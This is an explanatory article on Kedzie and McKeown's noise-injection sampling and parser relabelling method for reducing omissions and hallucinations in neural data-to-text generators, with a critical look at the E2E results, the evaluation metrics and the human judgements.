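# Kathleen McKeown and Chris Kedzie on faithful data-to-text generation and noise injection sampling

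## The task and its two main errors

Data-to-text generation means writing sentences that express structured data, such as a match report from a box score or a restaurant recommendation from a database entry. Most recent generators are neural networks that learn from pairs of data and human-written text. They usually write fluent sentences, but they often leave out facts or add facts that aren't in the data. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and her doctoral student Chris Kedzie worked on this problem in two papers. In 2019 they showed that a simple generator makes far fewer errors after retraining on its own noisy outputs, which a parser has labelled with the facts they express. In 2020 they studied the order in which a generator receives its facts, along with extra training on phrases.

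Both papers use restaurant data from the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition that Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, report on in full. "End-to-end" means that the generator learns from whole pairs of data and text, with no markup to show which words express which fact. Kedzie and McKeown (2019), in *A Good Sample is Hard to Find*, take this entry as their example:

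`inform(name[The Golden Curry], near[The Six Bells], familyFriendly[yes])`

The person who put it into English began with "Near The Six Bells is a venue that is children friendly" and finished with "named The Golden Curry".

The entry is a meaning representation, or MR. It starts with a dialogue act, which is the purpose of the sentence. Here the purpose is to inform, but in other datasets it may be to recommend or compare. The rest of the MR is an unordered list of attributes, also called slots, each with a field and a value. A text is faithful if it expresses every attribute in its MR correctly and adds no others, as the human sentence does, despite being clumsy.

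Suppose the meaning representation (MR) includes familyFriendly[yes]. "The Golden Curry is a venue near The Six Bells" contains an omission because it doesn't express that attribute. "The Golden Curry, near The Six Bells, does not admit children" expresses the attribute but gives it the wrong value. "The Golden Curry is a family-friendly venue near The Six Bells that serves Italian food" contains a hallucination, which in this field means an attribute that the text expresses but the MR does not contain. All three sentences are good English, and a reader without the MR cannot spot the errors.

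Systems in the challenge made all three mistakes on a single MR, for a coffee shop named Cotto near The Bakers. One system produced only "Cotto is a place near The Bakers", another described the coffee shop as a pub, and the organizers' baseline added a low price range.

Omissions are by far the most common error on these data. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) trained a plain neural generator on the original E2E texts and measured its errors as a percentage of the attributes in the test MRs. Missing attributes came to 15.77%, wrong values to 0.11% and additions to 0.06%. They note that studies of image captioning, machine translation and sports reporting mostly describe hallucination instead. Hallucinations are rarer here but can still cause harm, since a customer may act on what a dialogue system tells them about a restaurant.

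### How a neural generator produces a sentence

The generators in both papers are encoder-decoders, also known as sequence-to-sequence models, so the MR must first be turned into a sequence of tokens. For E2E, which has eight possible attributes, Kedzie and McKeown gave each attribute a fixed position in the sequence and put a "not applicable" token there when the MR lacked that attribute. The Golden Curry's sequence therefore has three values and five "not applicable" tokens.

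The encoder, a neural network, turns these tokens into lists of numbers. A second network, the decoder, then builds the sentence one word at a time. At each step it has a hidden state, a list of numbers (512 in the 2019 models) that carries information about the sentence so far. From the hidden state and the encoder's output it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A mechanism called attention sets how much each input token counts at that step. The program picks a word, feeds it back into the decoder and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker. The probability of a whole sentence *y* for an input *x* is the product of the word probabilities:

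p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_N | y₁ … y_{N−1}, x)

Training adjusts the networks so that the human-written sentences get a high probability.

This procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the MR. As Dušek and colleagues note in their challenge report, a plain encoder-decoder has no control over whether it expresses every attribute, and its training does not require attention to fall on each attribute exactly once. A sentence that omits the family-friendly attribute can still be very probable, especially when some of the crowdsourced training texts also omit attributes.

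A generator can pick its words in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most likely next word at every step and never goes back. Beam decoding keeps several likely partial sentences at each step. Suppose that "The" has a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Near" 0.4, and that the best second word has a probability of 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "Near". Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces a two-word opening with a probability of 0.30. A beam of two keeps both first words and finds the opening that starts with "Near", which has a probability of 0.36.

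A more probable sentence is not necessarily more accurate, so many systems add reranking. Beam search supplies a list of candidates, and a separate program moves up those that best cover the meaning representation. This helps only if the list contains a faithful sentence. Kedzie and McKeown wanted a generator reliable enough to work without reranking, and if possible without beam search.

The network also seldom gives a high probability to a restaurant name that occurs only a handful of times in training, even when the MR includes it. The usual remedy is delexicalization, which replaces names in the training text with placeholders and fills in the actual names after generation. The Golden Curry sentence becomes "Near NEAR is a venue that is children friendly named NAME." The network then has to learn only where a name goes.

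Delexicalization works only for values that appear word for word in the text. Restaurant names usually do, but a writer may express area[riverside] as "near the river", which a placeholder can't replace. For E2E, most neural systems delexicalize only the *name* and *near* attributes. Because delexicalization may be difficult or impossible in other domains, Kedzie and McKeown trained their E2E generators both with placeholders and with the full names, which are much harder to generate correctly.

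### Counting errors and comparing wording

The standard count of unfaithfulness is the semantic error rate, or SER. Kedzie and McKeown (2020), in *Controllable Meaning Representation to Text Generation*, define it as:

SER = (missing + wrong + added attributes) / (attributes in the MRs)

The MR for The Golden Curry has three attributes, and its sentence omits one. The MR for Cotto also has three, and its sentence adds a price range. A third MR, from the challenge, has four attributes: the name Clowns, the type coffee shop, a customer rating of 3 out of 5, and a location near All Bar One. One system's output for it was "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One", which gives the wrong type and omits the rating. Together, the three sentences have four errors over ten attributes, an SER of 40%.

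Additions increase the numerator of the SER but not the denominator, so the rate can in principle exceed 100%. Definitions also vary a little. The challenge report, for example, counts repeated attributes as errors. The E2E test set has 630 MRs with an average of 6.91 attributes each, or about 4,350 in total, so 44 errors give an SER of roughly 1%.

SER doesn't measure style, so researchers mostly use BLEU for that, a score borrowed from machine translation that measures word overlap with human references. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference. It then combines the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short.

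Inserting "not" before "children friendly" in the human sentence about The Golden Curry shows the weakness. The new sentence is false, but 15 of its 16 words occur in the original, as do 13 of its 15 word pairs, 11 of its 14 triples and 9 of its 13 runs of four, giving a BLEU score of about 82 out of 100. A faithful paraphrase, "The Golden Curry welcomes families and is close to The Six Bells", shares no run of four words with the original and, scored alone, gets zero. In practice, BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, and E2E supplies about seven references per test MR. This makes the score less erratic, but a single false word still lowers it very little.

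*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) found that word-overlap metrics only weakly reflect human judgements of neural generators' output. Dušek and colleagues later found the same across the systems in the E2E challenge, where word-overlap scores had correlations below 0.2 with human ratings.

Human ratings of fluency are no more reliable as a guide to accuracy. One entry from Sheffield, a plain encoder-decoder, came first for naturalness, which judges rated without seeing the MR. Only 5% of its outputs covered their MRs perfectly, according to an automatic check. When judges saw the MR and rated overall quality, the same system came last of 21.

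### The datasets and the rival systems

The 2019 paper uses three datasets. E2E, the restaurant set, has 42,061 training examples, Laptops has 7,944 and TVs has 4,221. E2E has only the inform act, and none of its test MRs occurs in the training data. Its test MRs are longer than its training MRs, which average 5.52 attributes.

The Laptops and TVs datasets, which Tsung-Hsien Wen and colleagues introduced in 2016, contain sentences like those a shop assistant would say. They have many more dialogue acts, such as comparing two laptops by weight or reporting how many models fit a request. An attribute can occur twice in one MR with different values, and a customer can have no preference about it. Kedzie and McKeown delexicalized every attribute they could in both datasets to match the existing evaluation script, which only checks for the right placeholders.

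They compared their generators with four systems:

- Slug, the overall winner of the E2E challenge, combines three encoder-decoders. Each proposes ten sentences by beam search, and a reranker matches the candidates against the MR and penalizes any attribute it cannot find.
- SC-LSTM, an earlier neural generator by Wen and colleagues, has a learned gate that tracks which attributes the sentence still has to express. It serves as a comparison on Laptops and TVs only.
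- DANGNT, an E2E entry, uses hand-written grammar rules, first to choose the phrases of a delexicalized sentence and then to choose wording for the values.
- TUDA, also an E2E entry, fills in sentence templates that its designers wrote by hand.

TUDA's results are a reason not to rely on BLEU alone. It scored 56.57 against Slug's 66.19, but the challenge's automatic check found no semantic errors in its output, and human judges ranked it second to Slug for overall quality. Its output was monotonous, with the smallest vocabulary of any system in the competition. A neural generator that matched TUDA's accuracy without hand-written templates would be a real gain.

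### McKeown's earlier generators

McKeown had spent decades on hand-built generators. In *Floating Constraints in Lexical Choice* (1997), Elhadad, Robin and McKeown described a design they had used for student course advice, basketball summaries and stock market reports, among other things. A planner selects the content, a separate component chooses the words, and a grammar then arranges and inflects them.

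The interesting problem was word choice. A program can report that the Denver Nuggets "beat" the Boston Celtics "with a narrow margin", or combine the result and the manner in one verb and say they "edged out" the Celtics. The designers had to state explicitly what makes one wording better than the other, so they could trace a word back to the fact that led to it, which an encoder-decoder does not allow.

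McKeown used the same basketball example in a 2016 talk, in *Uphill Battles in Language Generation*. Her slides list robustness and good results in summarization among the gains of the newer methods, while the losses include the "ability to reason about the constraints on language usage", such as when to use different words and styles. On the last slide she asks, "Can we marry the two?"

She returned to the subject in July 2020, in a keynote to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. In the abstract of *Rewriting the Past*, McKeown (2020) asks where neural networks have been most successful and where earlier approaches "might still be valuable". According to the website TOPBOTS, she also said that benchmarks typically capture the common cases, but researchers need to look at the rare ones.

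The 2019 paper falls between the two talks. A neural network produces the sentences, and in the main version hand-written rules determine which facts each one expresses. McKeown's CV lists a best paper award for the paper at that year's International Natural Language Generation Conference (INLG) in Tokyo. Kedzie finished his doctorate in 2021.

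## Sampling with noise, labelling the samples and retraining

Kedzie and McKeown's 2019 method trains a base generator on the human-written data alone, then uses it to generate a large number of new sentences. Many of these don't match the MRs they were generated from, so the parser has to relabel them before they are used for retraining.

### The base generator and the Burger King problem

The first generator is deliberately plain, with attention but no other special machinery, such as a way of copying names from the input. Its encoder and decoder consist of two layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one token at a time and use learned gates to control how much of their old state to keep. The encoder processes the MR in one direction only, because a two-way version did worse in early tests. Kedzie and McKeown trained the generator on E2E for 500 passes through the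 data and kept the version with the best BLEU score on the validation set.

Kedzie and McKeown first repaired some of the training labels. The crowd workers who wrote the E2E texts could skip an attribute if they thought it unimportant. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, checked 50 of the texts and found that 22% omitted something from the MR and 18% added something. Writers often called a place a restaurant when the MR gave no type, so Kedzie and McKeown added eatType[restaurant] to the MR in those cases. They made similar corrections where the MR gave a price of "cheap" and the writer had named a sum, or the reverse. They did not change the test set. Their main method also keeps the sentence and corrects its label.

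A more persistent problem appeared when they trained the generator with full names instead of placeholders. They made up an MR with three attributes, including near[Burger King], and ran beam search with a beam size of 512, which is far too large for practical use. None of the resulting sentences contained "Burger King".

The training data did include near[Burger King], but only in MRs with all eight attributes, never in shorter ones. This was the gap, since the name itself was common: Burger King was the most frequent value of *near* in the E2E training data (Shen, Fried and colleagues, 2019, *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*). A wider beam does little about this, because the sentences in a beam tend to be slight variations on one another.

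### Noise in place of random words

The obvious way to get more variety is ancestral sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for "The" and 0.4 for "Near", about four sentences in ten would start with "Near".

Each word the program samples could be a bad one, so longer sentences are more likely to contain a mistake. If 2% of the probability at each step belongs to words that don't fit, a sentence of 23 words has a 1 − 0.98²³, or about 37%, chance of containing at least one. The program may also never draw rare names unless it first flattens the distribution with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, it takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A name that was 100 times less likely than the most likely word is then only 10 times less likely, but the same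 is true of any ungrammatical word that started with the same probability as the name.

Kedzie and McKeown give three ancestral samples for a restaurant named The Cambridge Blue. Two are faithful and fluent, and the third is a string of fragments: "Italian restaurant, the Cambridge Blue, has a high customer rating." Three samples are weak evidence against a sampling method, and they do not report retraining a generator on ancestral samples.

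Better evidence comes from *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (Cho, 2016), which introduced noisy decoding to improve machine translation rather than to create training data. To improve on greedy decoding, Cho ran many greedy decoders in parallel, added random noise to the hidden states of each, and kept the translation that had the highest probability under the model without noise. On English-to-Czech test sentences, greedy decoding alone scored 16.66 BLEU. Fifty runs of ancestral sampling raised the score only to 16.76, while fifty noisy greedy runs raised it to 18.03. Beam search with a beam of five still did better, at 18.56, so for translation the technique mainly helps greedy decoding.

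Cho argues that training fills the space of hidden states with representations of plausible sentences. A small change to one valid state therefore usually produces another valid state, and so a different but well-formed sentence. This isn't true of word sequences, most of which are nonsense.

Kedzie and McKeown write the noise as follows:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ ~ N(0, (σ₀²/i) · I)

Here hᵢ is the decoder's hidden state at word *i*, and εᵢ is a list of 512 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ₀²/i, which gives a standard deviation of σ₀/√i. For the Cambridge Blue samples σ₀ was 1, so the standard deviation was 1 at the first word, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.2 at the twenty-fifth. The numbers in a GRU's state always lie between −1 and 1, so the noise at the first word is as large as the state itself. The decoder then takes the most likely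 word given the noisy state, as in ordinary greedy decoding, so all the variety comes from the noise.

Early noise changes the content because the opening of a sentence determines much of what follows. Once the decoder has produced "The Cambridge Blue is a restaurant located", it has to name a location, even if the MR contains none. The hidden state probably also tracks which attributes the sentence has already expressed, so noise can lead the decoder to skip some attributes. Later in the sentence, the noise is usually too weak to change which word the decoder ranks highest, so the rest stays grammatical.

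Cho's original version uses gentler noise and adds it at a different point. The standard deviation is σ₀/t at step *t*, so from a starting value of 1 it would fall to 0.25 at the fourth word and 0.04 at the twenty-fifth. In practice, Cho started between 0.1 and 0.5. The gentler noise suits a search for the single most probable translation, whereas Kedzie and McKeown wanted unusual sentences. Cho also adds the noise to the previous state before the network computes the next one, so every disturbance carries into all later states. The 2019 formula adds the noise to the current state, but the paper describes a similar effect, in which the first few steps take the decoder to "a novel hidden state space" and it continues from there. Neither method adds noise during training, unlike the later technique for large language models that Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Noise Augmented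 Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*.

With noise injection, the generator that had failed with a beam of 512 produced more than 10,000 new sentences containing "Burger King".

### Turning a wrong sentence into a correct training pair

Noisy samples are fluent, but they often drop or invent attributes. The MR for The Cambridge Blue was:

`inform(name[The Cambridge Blue], eatType[restaurant], customerRating[high], food[Italian])`

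One of the noisy samples for it was "The Cambridge Blue is a restaurant located near the Bakers." This sentence omits the Italian food and the high rating, and it hallucinates a location. Three errors over four attributes give a semantic error rate of 75%, and a system that kept only faithful outputs would discard it.

The parser works from the sentence alone. For this one it should return:

`inform(name[The Cambridge Blue], eatType[restaurant], near[The Bakers])`

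The sentence has no errors when measured against this MR. Kedzie and McKeown therefore drop the MR used to generate it and store the sentence with the MR that the parser found. This gives them a valid training pair, quite possibly with a combination of attributes that no human writer had covered.

McKeown and Kedzie preferred errors of content to errors of grammar because relabelling can fix only errors of content. A new label can make "located near the Bakers" correct, but a string of fragments would stay ungrammatical, and a generator trained on fragments would learn to write them.

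Relabelling also lets a generator improve by training on its own output. If each sample kept its original MR, retraining would reinforce the generator's errors. The parser adds information because it is much easier to detect "near the Bakers" in a finished sentence than to make a generator express that attribute whenever the MR includes it.

### The two parsers

The method now depends on accurate labels. Parsing free text into facts is generally hard, but it is easier here because the generator's sentences follow a limited number of patterns, even with noise, and the MRs are flat lists of largely independent attributes. For each attribute, the parser only has to decide whether the sentence expresses it and with which value. For Laptops and TVs, it must also identify the dialogue act, which stock phrases such as "we recommend" usually indicate.

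The main parser consists of hand-written patterns. Kedzie and McKeown went through both the human texts and the generator's outputs to write them. One pattern matches "is family friendly", "is kid friendly" and "is child friendly", and returns familyFriendly[yes]. Where the text contains placeholders, the parser just looks for them. It also checks that each attribute has only one match.

They designed the patterns for precision, so the attributes the parser reports should be right even if it misses some unusual phrasings. Losing a sentence matters little because the generator can always produce another, but a wrong label puts an error into the next generator's training data.

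However, the method sometimes keeps a sentence that contains an unrecognized phrase. One sample in the paper's appendix places The Phoenix "in the riverside area near the city centre, near the six bells". Its label includes the riverside area and The Six Bells but omits the city centre. Training on this pair slightly encourages a generator to hallucinate details missing from its input.

Writing patterns is tedious and would become a bottleneck with more complex MRs. (One of the two researchers spent about two weeks writing a much larger set of rules for their 2020 paper.) Kedzie and McKeown therefore also tried a parser that learns from the original training pairs. It has a separate convolutional neural network for each E2E attribute. The network turns each word into a list of 50 numbers and slides small filters along the sentence, each responding to a particular pattern of one, two or three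 words. It keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the sentence. From these responses, it computes a probability for every possible value of the attribute, including "not applicable". If the most probable value of any attribute has a probability below 50%, the program discards the sentence.

On the E2E validation set, the patterns had an average F-score of 0.93 and the classifiers 0.94. The F-score combines precision with recall, the share of the attributes present that the parser finds, and a perfect parser would score 1. Both scores were measured on human-written texts, and the paper gives no separate figures for the generated samples. The generator's sentences are more uniform, so accuracy on them may well be higher, though not necessarily equal for the two parsers.

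### The sampling loop

For E2E, the program goes through these steps:

1. Choose a size for the new MR. The name is always included, and the program picks the other attributes at random, each with the same chance.
2. Choose a value for each attribute, with a probability inversely proportional to its frequency in the training data. If Italian food is five times as common as Japanese food, the program picks Japanese five times as often.
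3. Generate 200 sentences for this MR with noise injection.
4. Keep the 20 sentences with the highest average log-probability per word according to the base generator. Averaging prevents long sentences from losing out merely because they multiply more probabilities together.
5. Remove any sentence that the generator has produced before.
6. Parse the remaining sentences, discard those without a valid parse, and add the rest to the new data with their new labels.

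The program repeats this 25,000 times for every valid MR size. The second step gives the generator unfamiliar inputs by choosing rare values, whereas the fourth keeps only the likeliest tenth of its sentences, which protects fluency but favours conventional wording.

E2E MRs have three to eight attributes. The program creates 25,000 new MRs for each of these six sizes, which gives 150,000 MRs and 30 million raw sentences. The likelihood cut leaves at most 3 million sentences. For Laptops and TVs, the program creates 25,000 MRs for each combination of dialogue act and number of attributes in the original data. The table shows how many sentences remained.

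| Dataset | Parser | Human-written pairs | Sampled pairs | Sampled pairs per human-written pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E, placeholders | Patterns | 42,061 | 501,909 | 12 |
| E2E, placeholders | Classifiers | 42,061 | 384,436 | 9 |
| E2E, full names | Patterns | 42,061 | 1,591,778 | 38 |
| Laptops | Patterns | 7,944 | 373,468 | 47 |
| TVs | Patterns | 4,221 | 33,478 | 8 |

More than half of the 3 million E2E candidates with full names were kept, compared with about a sixth of those with placeholders when the same type of parser was used. Duplicates probably account for much of the gap, because two sentences that differ only in the restaurant's name become identical once a placeholder replaces it.

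In the last stage, Kedzie and McKeown trained a new generator from scratch on the human-written and sampled pairs together. They kept the same architecture and settings, except that they cut training from 500 passes to 50 because the models converged much faster. With placeholders and patterns, 50 passes over the larger E2E set come to about 27 million examples, compared with 21 million for the base generator. Any large gain in accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from the sampled pairs, which make up 92% of the combined set, rather than from longer training.

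### A speaker and a listener

Kedzie and McKeown compare their method with rational speech act models, in which a speaker chooses words by working out how a listener would interpret them. *Learning in the Rational Speech Acts Model* (Monroe and Potts, 2015) illustrates the idea with a game in which the speaker must identify one man among several by mentioning a feature.

In a version with two men, the first has a beard and glasses, the second has only glasses, and the speaker has one word to identify the first. A literal speaker picks "beard" or "glasses" with equal probability, since both are true. A listener who hears "beard" is certain the speaker means the first man. A literal speaker would say "glasses" half the time for the first man and every time for the second, so a listener who hears "glasses" gives the first man a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. A pragmatic speaker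 weights the two words by these chances of success, 1 and 1/3, and picks "beard" with a probability of 0.75.

Shen and colleagues applied this reasoning to E2E. Their speaker is an existing neural generator, and their listener is a classifier that estimates the value of each attribute from a sentence, much like the learned parser of Kedzie and McKeown. Beam search supplies the candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest score:

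score(y | x) = L(x | y)^λ × S₀(y | x)^(1−λ)

S₀ is the generator's probability for sentence *y* given MR *x*, L is the listener's probability of recovering *x* from *y*, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose λ is 0.5. A short sentence with a generator probability of 0.04 and a listener probability of 0.01 scores 0.02. A fuller sentence with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.90 scores about 0.095, so it ranks higher even though its generator probability is lower.

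In an example from Shen and colleagues, the MR for a coffee shop named Fitzbillies has seven attributes. The generator alone produced "Fitzbillies is a family friendly coffee shop located near the river", which leaves out the food, the price and the rating. With the listener, the system expressed all seven. On the full test set, BLEU rose from 66.52 to 68.60.

Like any reranker, the listener has to score candidates every time the system writes a sentence, and it can't fix the omission if none of them mentions Burger King. Kedzie and McKeown use their parser only to prepare the training data, and the retrained generator then runs without it. They write that the new generator "is learning from the composition of the two", meaning the base generator and the parser.

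The 2019 method loosely resembles a rational speech act model, which starts from a fixed MR and looks for a sentence from which a listener could recover it. The 2019 method instead keeps the sentence and accepts whatever MR the parser recovers. A listener that knew the original MR for The Cambridge Blue would reject the sentence about the Bakers, whereas relabelling turns it into training data. Relabelling matters most for combinations that the base generator almost never gets right when given them as input, because a filter that required the original MR would leave very few examples of them. Kedzie and McKeown regard the theory behind rational speech acts as largely separate from their approach, and suggest that combining the two would be interesting.

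## How far errors fell, and at what cost

Kedzie and McKeown tested each generator on the 630 MRs in the E2E test set. They ran their hand-written patterns over every output and counted the attributes that didn't match the MR. The table shows these counts next to the BLEU scores. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for greedy decoding and the second for beam decoding with a beam of eight.

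| System | Errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Slug | 67 | 66.19 |
| DANGNT | 76 | 59.90 |
| TUDA | 0 | 56.57 |
| Base generator, placeholders | 115 / 83 | 66.91 / 67.13 |
| Retrained, placeholders, labels from patterns | 0 / 0 | 65.57 / 66.28 |
| Retrained, placeholders, labels from classifiers | 19 / 3 | 63.76 / 64.23 |
| Base generator, full names | 333 / 341 | 60.35 / 61.81 |
| Retrained, full names, labels from patterns | 127 / 121 | 64.74 / 64.81 |

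With placeholders and greedy decoding, the base generator made 115 errors, more than Slug, and had a semantic error rate (SER) of about 2.6%. After retraining with labels from the patterns, it made none, even though greedy decoding produces only one sentence, without checking it for errors. TUDA's hand-written templates also made no errors, but their BLEU score was nine points lower.

For the base generator, beam search reduced the errors in most attributes from 92 to 23 but raised those in *familyFriendly* from 23 to 60. Beam search may favour sentences that leave this attribute out, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole sentence. The paper breaks errors down by attribute but doesn't separate omissions from wrong values or hallucinations, so its counts can't confirm this.

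With full names, the base generator made most of its errors in *name* and *near* (286 of 333 with greedy decoding), which is the Burger King problem across the whole test set. Retraining eliminated these errors with greedy decoding and left two with beam search. But errors in *food* rose from 14 to 125 with greedy decoding and from 0 to 119 with beam search, and they make up nearly all the remaining errors. Kedzie and McKeown say only that training is less stable with full names.

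BLEU is a poor guide to these errors. The base generator with placeholders scored higher than Slug while making 48 more errors. Retraining with pattern labels lowered its BLEU score with greedy decoding by 1.3 points but raised its score on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems, from 44.95 to 45.56. Labels from the classifiers lowered BLEU by about three points. With full names, BLEU rose by three to four points, which may simply reflect more correct restaurant names.

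### Laptops and TVs

The lowest earlier error rates were 0.79% on Laptops, from SC-LSTM, and 1.67% on TVs, from Slug. The retrained generator's error rates were 0.14% on Laptops and 0.20% on TVs with beam decoding, and 0.13% and 0.28% with greedy decoding.

Retraining accounts for only part of the improvement. The base generator with beam decoding already beat the earlier systems, with an error rate of 0.72% on both datasets. Retraining produced most of the improvement over SC-LSTM on Laptops, but only about a third of the improvement over Slug on TVs.

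BLEU scores were about 15 points below those of the earlier systems on Laptops and 20 points below on TVs. Kedzie and McKeown found that the evaluation script had calculated the earlier scores from five outputs per MR, whereas they produced only one. They suggested that this may explain the gap, but did not test it by producing five outputs themselves. The base generator had almost the same scores, so retraining isn't the cause.

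### What two human judges found

Two undergraduates not involved in the research judged six versions of the generator. For each version, they compared 100 random E2E outputs with Slug's and decided which was more correct and which was better written, with ties allowed. Kedzie and McKeown resolved disagreements in Slug's favour. Slug's sentence won if either student preferred it, and the result was a tie if one student preferred the new sentence and the other rated the two equal.

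| Version compared with Slug | More correct | Equal | Less correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, placeholders, beam | 7 | 89 | 4 |
| Retrained, placeholders, patterns, greedy | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Retrained, placeholders, patterns, beam | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Retrained, placeholders, classifiers, greedy | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Retrained, placeholders, classifiers, beam | 8 | 92 | 0 |
| Retrained, full names, patterns, greedy | 8 | 90 | 2 |

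Every retrained version tied with Slug in linguistic quality on all 100 outputs, partly because of the rule. The students disagreed about quality in 12% of cases, yet Slug won only three quality comparisons across all six versions. In nearly all the disagreements, then, one student must have preferred the new sentence while the other saw no difference.

The result for full names is harder to explain. The patterns found 125 *food* errors in that version's 630 outputs, about one in five. Slug made only ten such errors, so the students should have found the new sentence less correct in roughly 20 of the 100 comparisons, but they did so in only two. Either the patterns failed to match some correct descriptions of food, or both students overlooked many missing or wrong ones. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, which leaves some doubt about both the automatic counts and the human judgements.

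For Laptops, Kedzie and McKeown didn't have the rival systems' outputs, so the students compared the retrained generator's sentences with human-written ones. For all 100 inform MRs they checked, they found the two equally correct. They rated the quality of the generator's sentence as better in 2 cases, equal in 91 and worse in 7. These results make the low BLEU scores on that dataset look much less serious.

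### Simpler sentences

Kedzie and McKeown suspected that the retrained generator had become more accurate by using a narrower range of expression. To check, they counted sentences and measured grammatical complexity with the revised Developmental Level scale, or D-Level, which comes from research on how children learn language. A program assigns each text to one of eight levels, and higher levels mean more complex syntax.

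| Source of the E2E texts | Sentences per text | Mean D-Level |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1.76 | 2.25 |
| Slug | 1.86 | 1.39 |
| Base, placeholders | 2.10 / 2.03 | 1.79 / 1.48 |
| Retrained, placeholders, patterns | 2.29 / 2.28 | 1.74 / 1.74 |
| Retrained, placeholders, classifiers | 1.76 / 1.75 | 1.77 / 1.87 |
| Base, full names | 2.18 / 2.20 | 1.84 / 1.50 |
| Retrained, full names, patterns | 2.20 / 2.17 | 1.39 / 1.45 |

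With placeholders and patterns, the retrained generator wrote about half a sentence more per text than people did. It often seems to add an attribute in a separate short sentence, such as "It is a family-friendly venue." This is safe but monotonous, and a person would be more likely to fit the attribute into an existing sentence.

The evidence for a loss of complexity is mixed. With full names and greedy decoding, the mean complexity level fell from 1.84 to 1.39. With placeholders and patterns, it fell by only 0.05 under greedy decoding and rose from 1.48 to 1.74 under beam decoding. The version with classifier labels and beam decoding had the highest level of any generator, 1.87, compared with 2.25 for the human writers, and it used about as many sentences per text as they did.

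The sampled training sentences probably explain much of this. With placeholders and patterns, they outnumber the human-written texts by 12 to 1 and have a mean D-Level of 1.76, close to the 1.74 of the generator trained on them.

Greedy and beam decoding also became more alike. With placeholders, the gap between their mean levels was 0.31 for the base generator, zero after retraining with pattern labels, and 0.10 after retraining with classifier labels. With full names, the gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.06. Kedzie and McKeown interpret this as a sign that the generator had concentrated its probability on fewer sentence structures. The smaller gap is useful because greedy decoding takes less computation, but it also suggests less variety.

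But a mean level doesn't measure variety directly, because a system could repeat one complex structure in every text. Dušek and colleagues measured variety more directly in their challenge report by counting distinct words. With restaurant names replaced by placeholders, Slug used 74 different words across the whole test set and TUDA 57, compared with 542 in a random selection of one human text per MR. Kedzie and McKeown give no such count, so their paper doesn't show whether the retrained generator is any less repetitive than TUDA.

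### Did the patterns grade their own work?

Kedzie and McKeown used the same patterns to label the training data and to count errors. If the patterns miss a phrase in labelling, as they did with "near the city centre" in the sample about The Phoenix, they will also miss it when the retrained generator adds it unprompted on the test set. The patterns also accepted another sample that places The Phoenix "in the riverside area near the riverside". A count of zero therefore means only that the patterns detected no errors.

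The run with classifier labels is a good test of this objection, because the patterns only scored its outputs. Errors still fell from 115 to 19 with greedy decoding and from 83 to 3 with beam decoding. The classifiers could make some of the same mistakes as the patterns, since they learned from the same human-written pairs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The human judgements are consistent with this. The challenge organizers' automatic check found errors in about 9% of Slug's outputs, so a faultless generator should beat Slug on correctness in about nine of 100 comparisons. The students judged the generator with pattern labels more correct than Slug in seven comparisons and less correct in none. But a tie doesn't prove that a sentence is correct, because both systems may have made the same mistake. Even if none of the 100 outputs had contained an error, the true share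 of faulty outputs could plausibly be as high as 3%.

Dušek and colleagues used a very similar setup in their study of noisy training data, where one pattern-matching script both corrected the training labels and scored the resulting generators. They checked 400 outputs by hand, 300 of them from generators trained on data the script had corrected, and found that it had scored only two wrongly. On human-written texts, the same script made at least one mistake in 39 of 200 cases. Pattern matching works much better on generated text because neural generators stick to common phrasings. This shows that using one set of patterns for both jobs need not distort the score much, though it doesn't validate Kedzie and McKeown's own patterns.

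Crowd workers in the E2E challenge found far more errors than the organizers' patterns did. Dušek and colleagues report that 100% of TUDA's outputs, 91% of Slug's and 88% of DANGNT's were fully correct according to the patterns. The crowd workers put all three at 74%, and no system scored higher. They marked 19% of TUDA's outputs as containing added information, which is hard to believe because TUDA fills in fixed templates. The raters' own mistakes seem to have capped the scores at 74%, so the scores probably don't show the systems' true error rates.

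A careful person reading all 630 outputs would judge them more reliably than either method. For their 2020 paper, Kedzie and McKeown did check and correct the automatic annotations by hand.

### Which part of the method helped?

Kedzie and McKeown corrected some training MRs, for example by adding eatType[restaurant], but these corrections can't explain the fall from 115 errors to zero. The base and retrained generators learned from the same corrected human-written data and differed only in the added samples.

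The comparison with Slug is less controlled because Slug, a competition entry, did not have these corrections. The corrections may have given the new generators an advantage on *eatType*, where even the base generator made no errors and Slug made nine. But the base generator made more errors than Slug overall, so the corrections alone would not have been enough to beat Slug.

It is much less clear how much the noise contributed. The sampled data differ from the original data in several ways at once:

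- There are many more examples.
- Rare attribute values come up more often.
- The program requests as many MRs with eight attributes as with three. A large share of the test MRs contain all eight attributes, so practice on long MRs may help by itself.
- The labels come from a parser and describe what each sentence expresses.

Kedzie and McKeown could have isolated the effect of the noise by retraining a generator on ancestral samples, with the same filter and parser. They report no such run, nor one that generated the new sentences with ordinary beam search. The Burger King test shows that noise can produce sentences that a very wide beam misses. But the likelihood filter might have removed most of the fragments that make ancestral samples risky, and the remaining samples might have worked about as well as those produced with noise.

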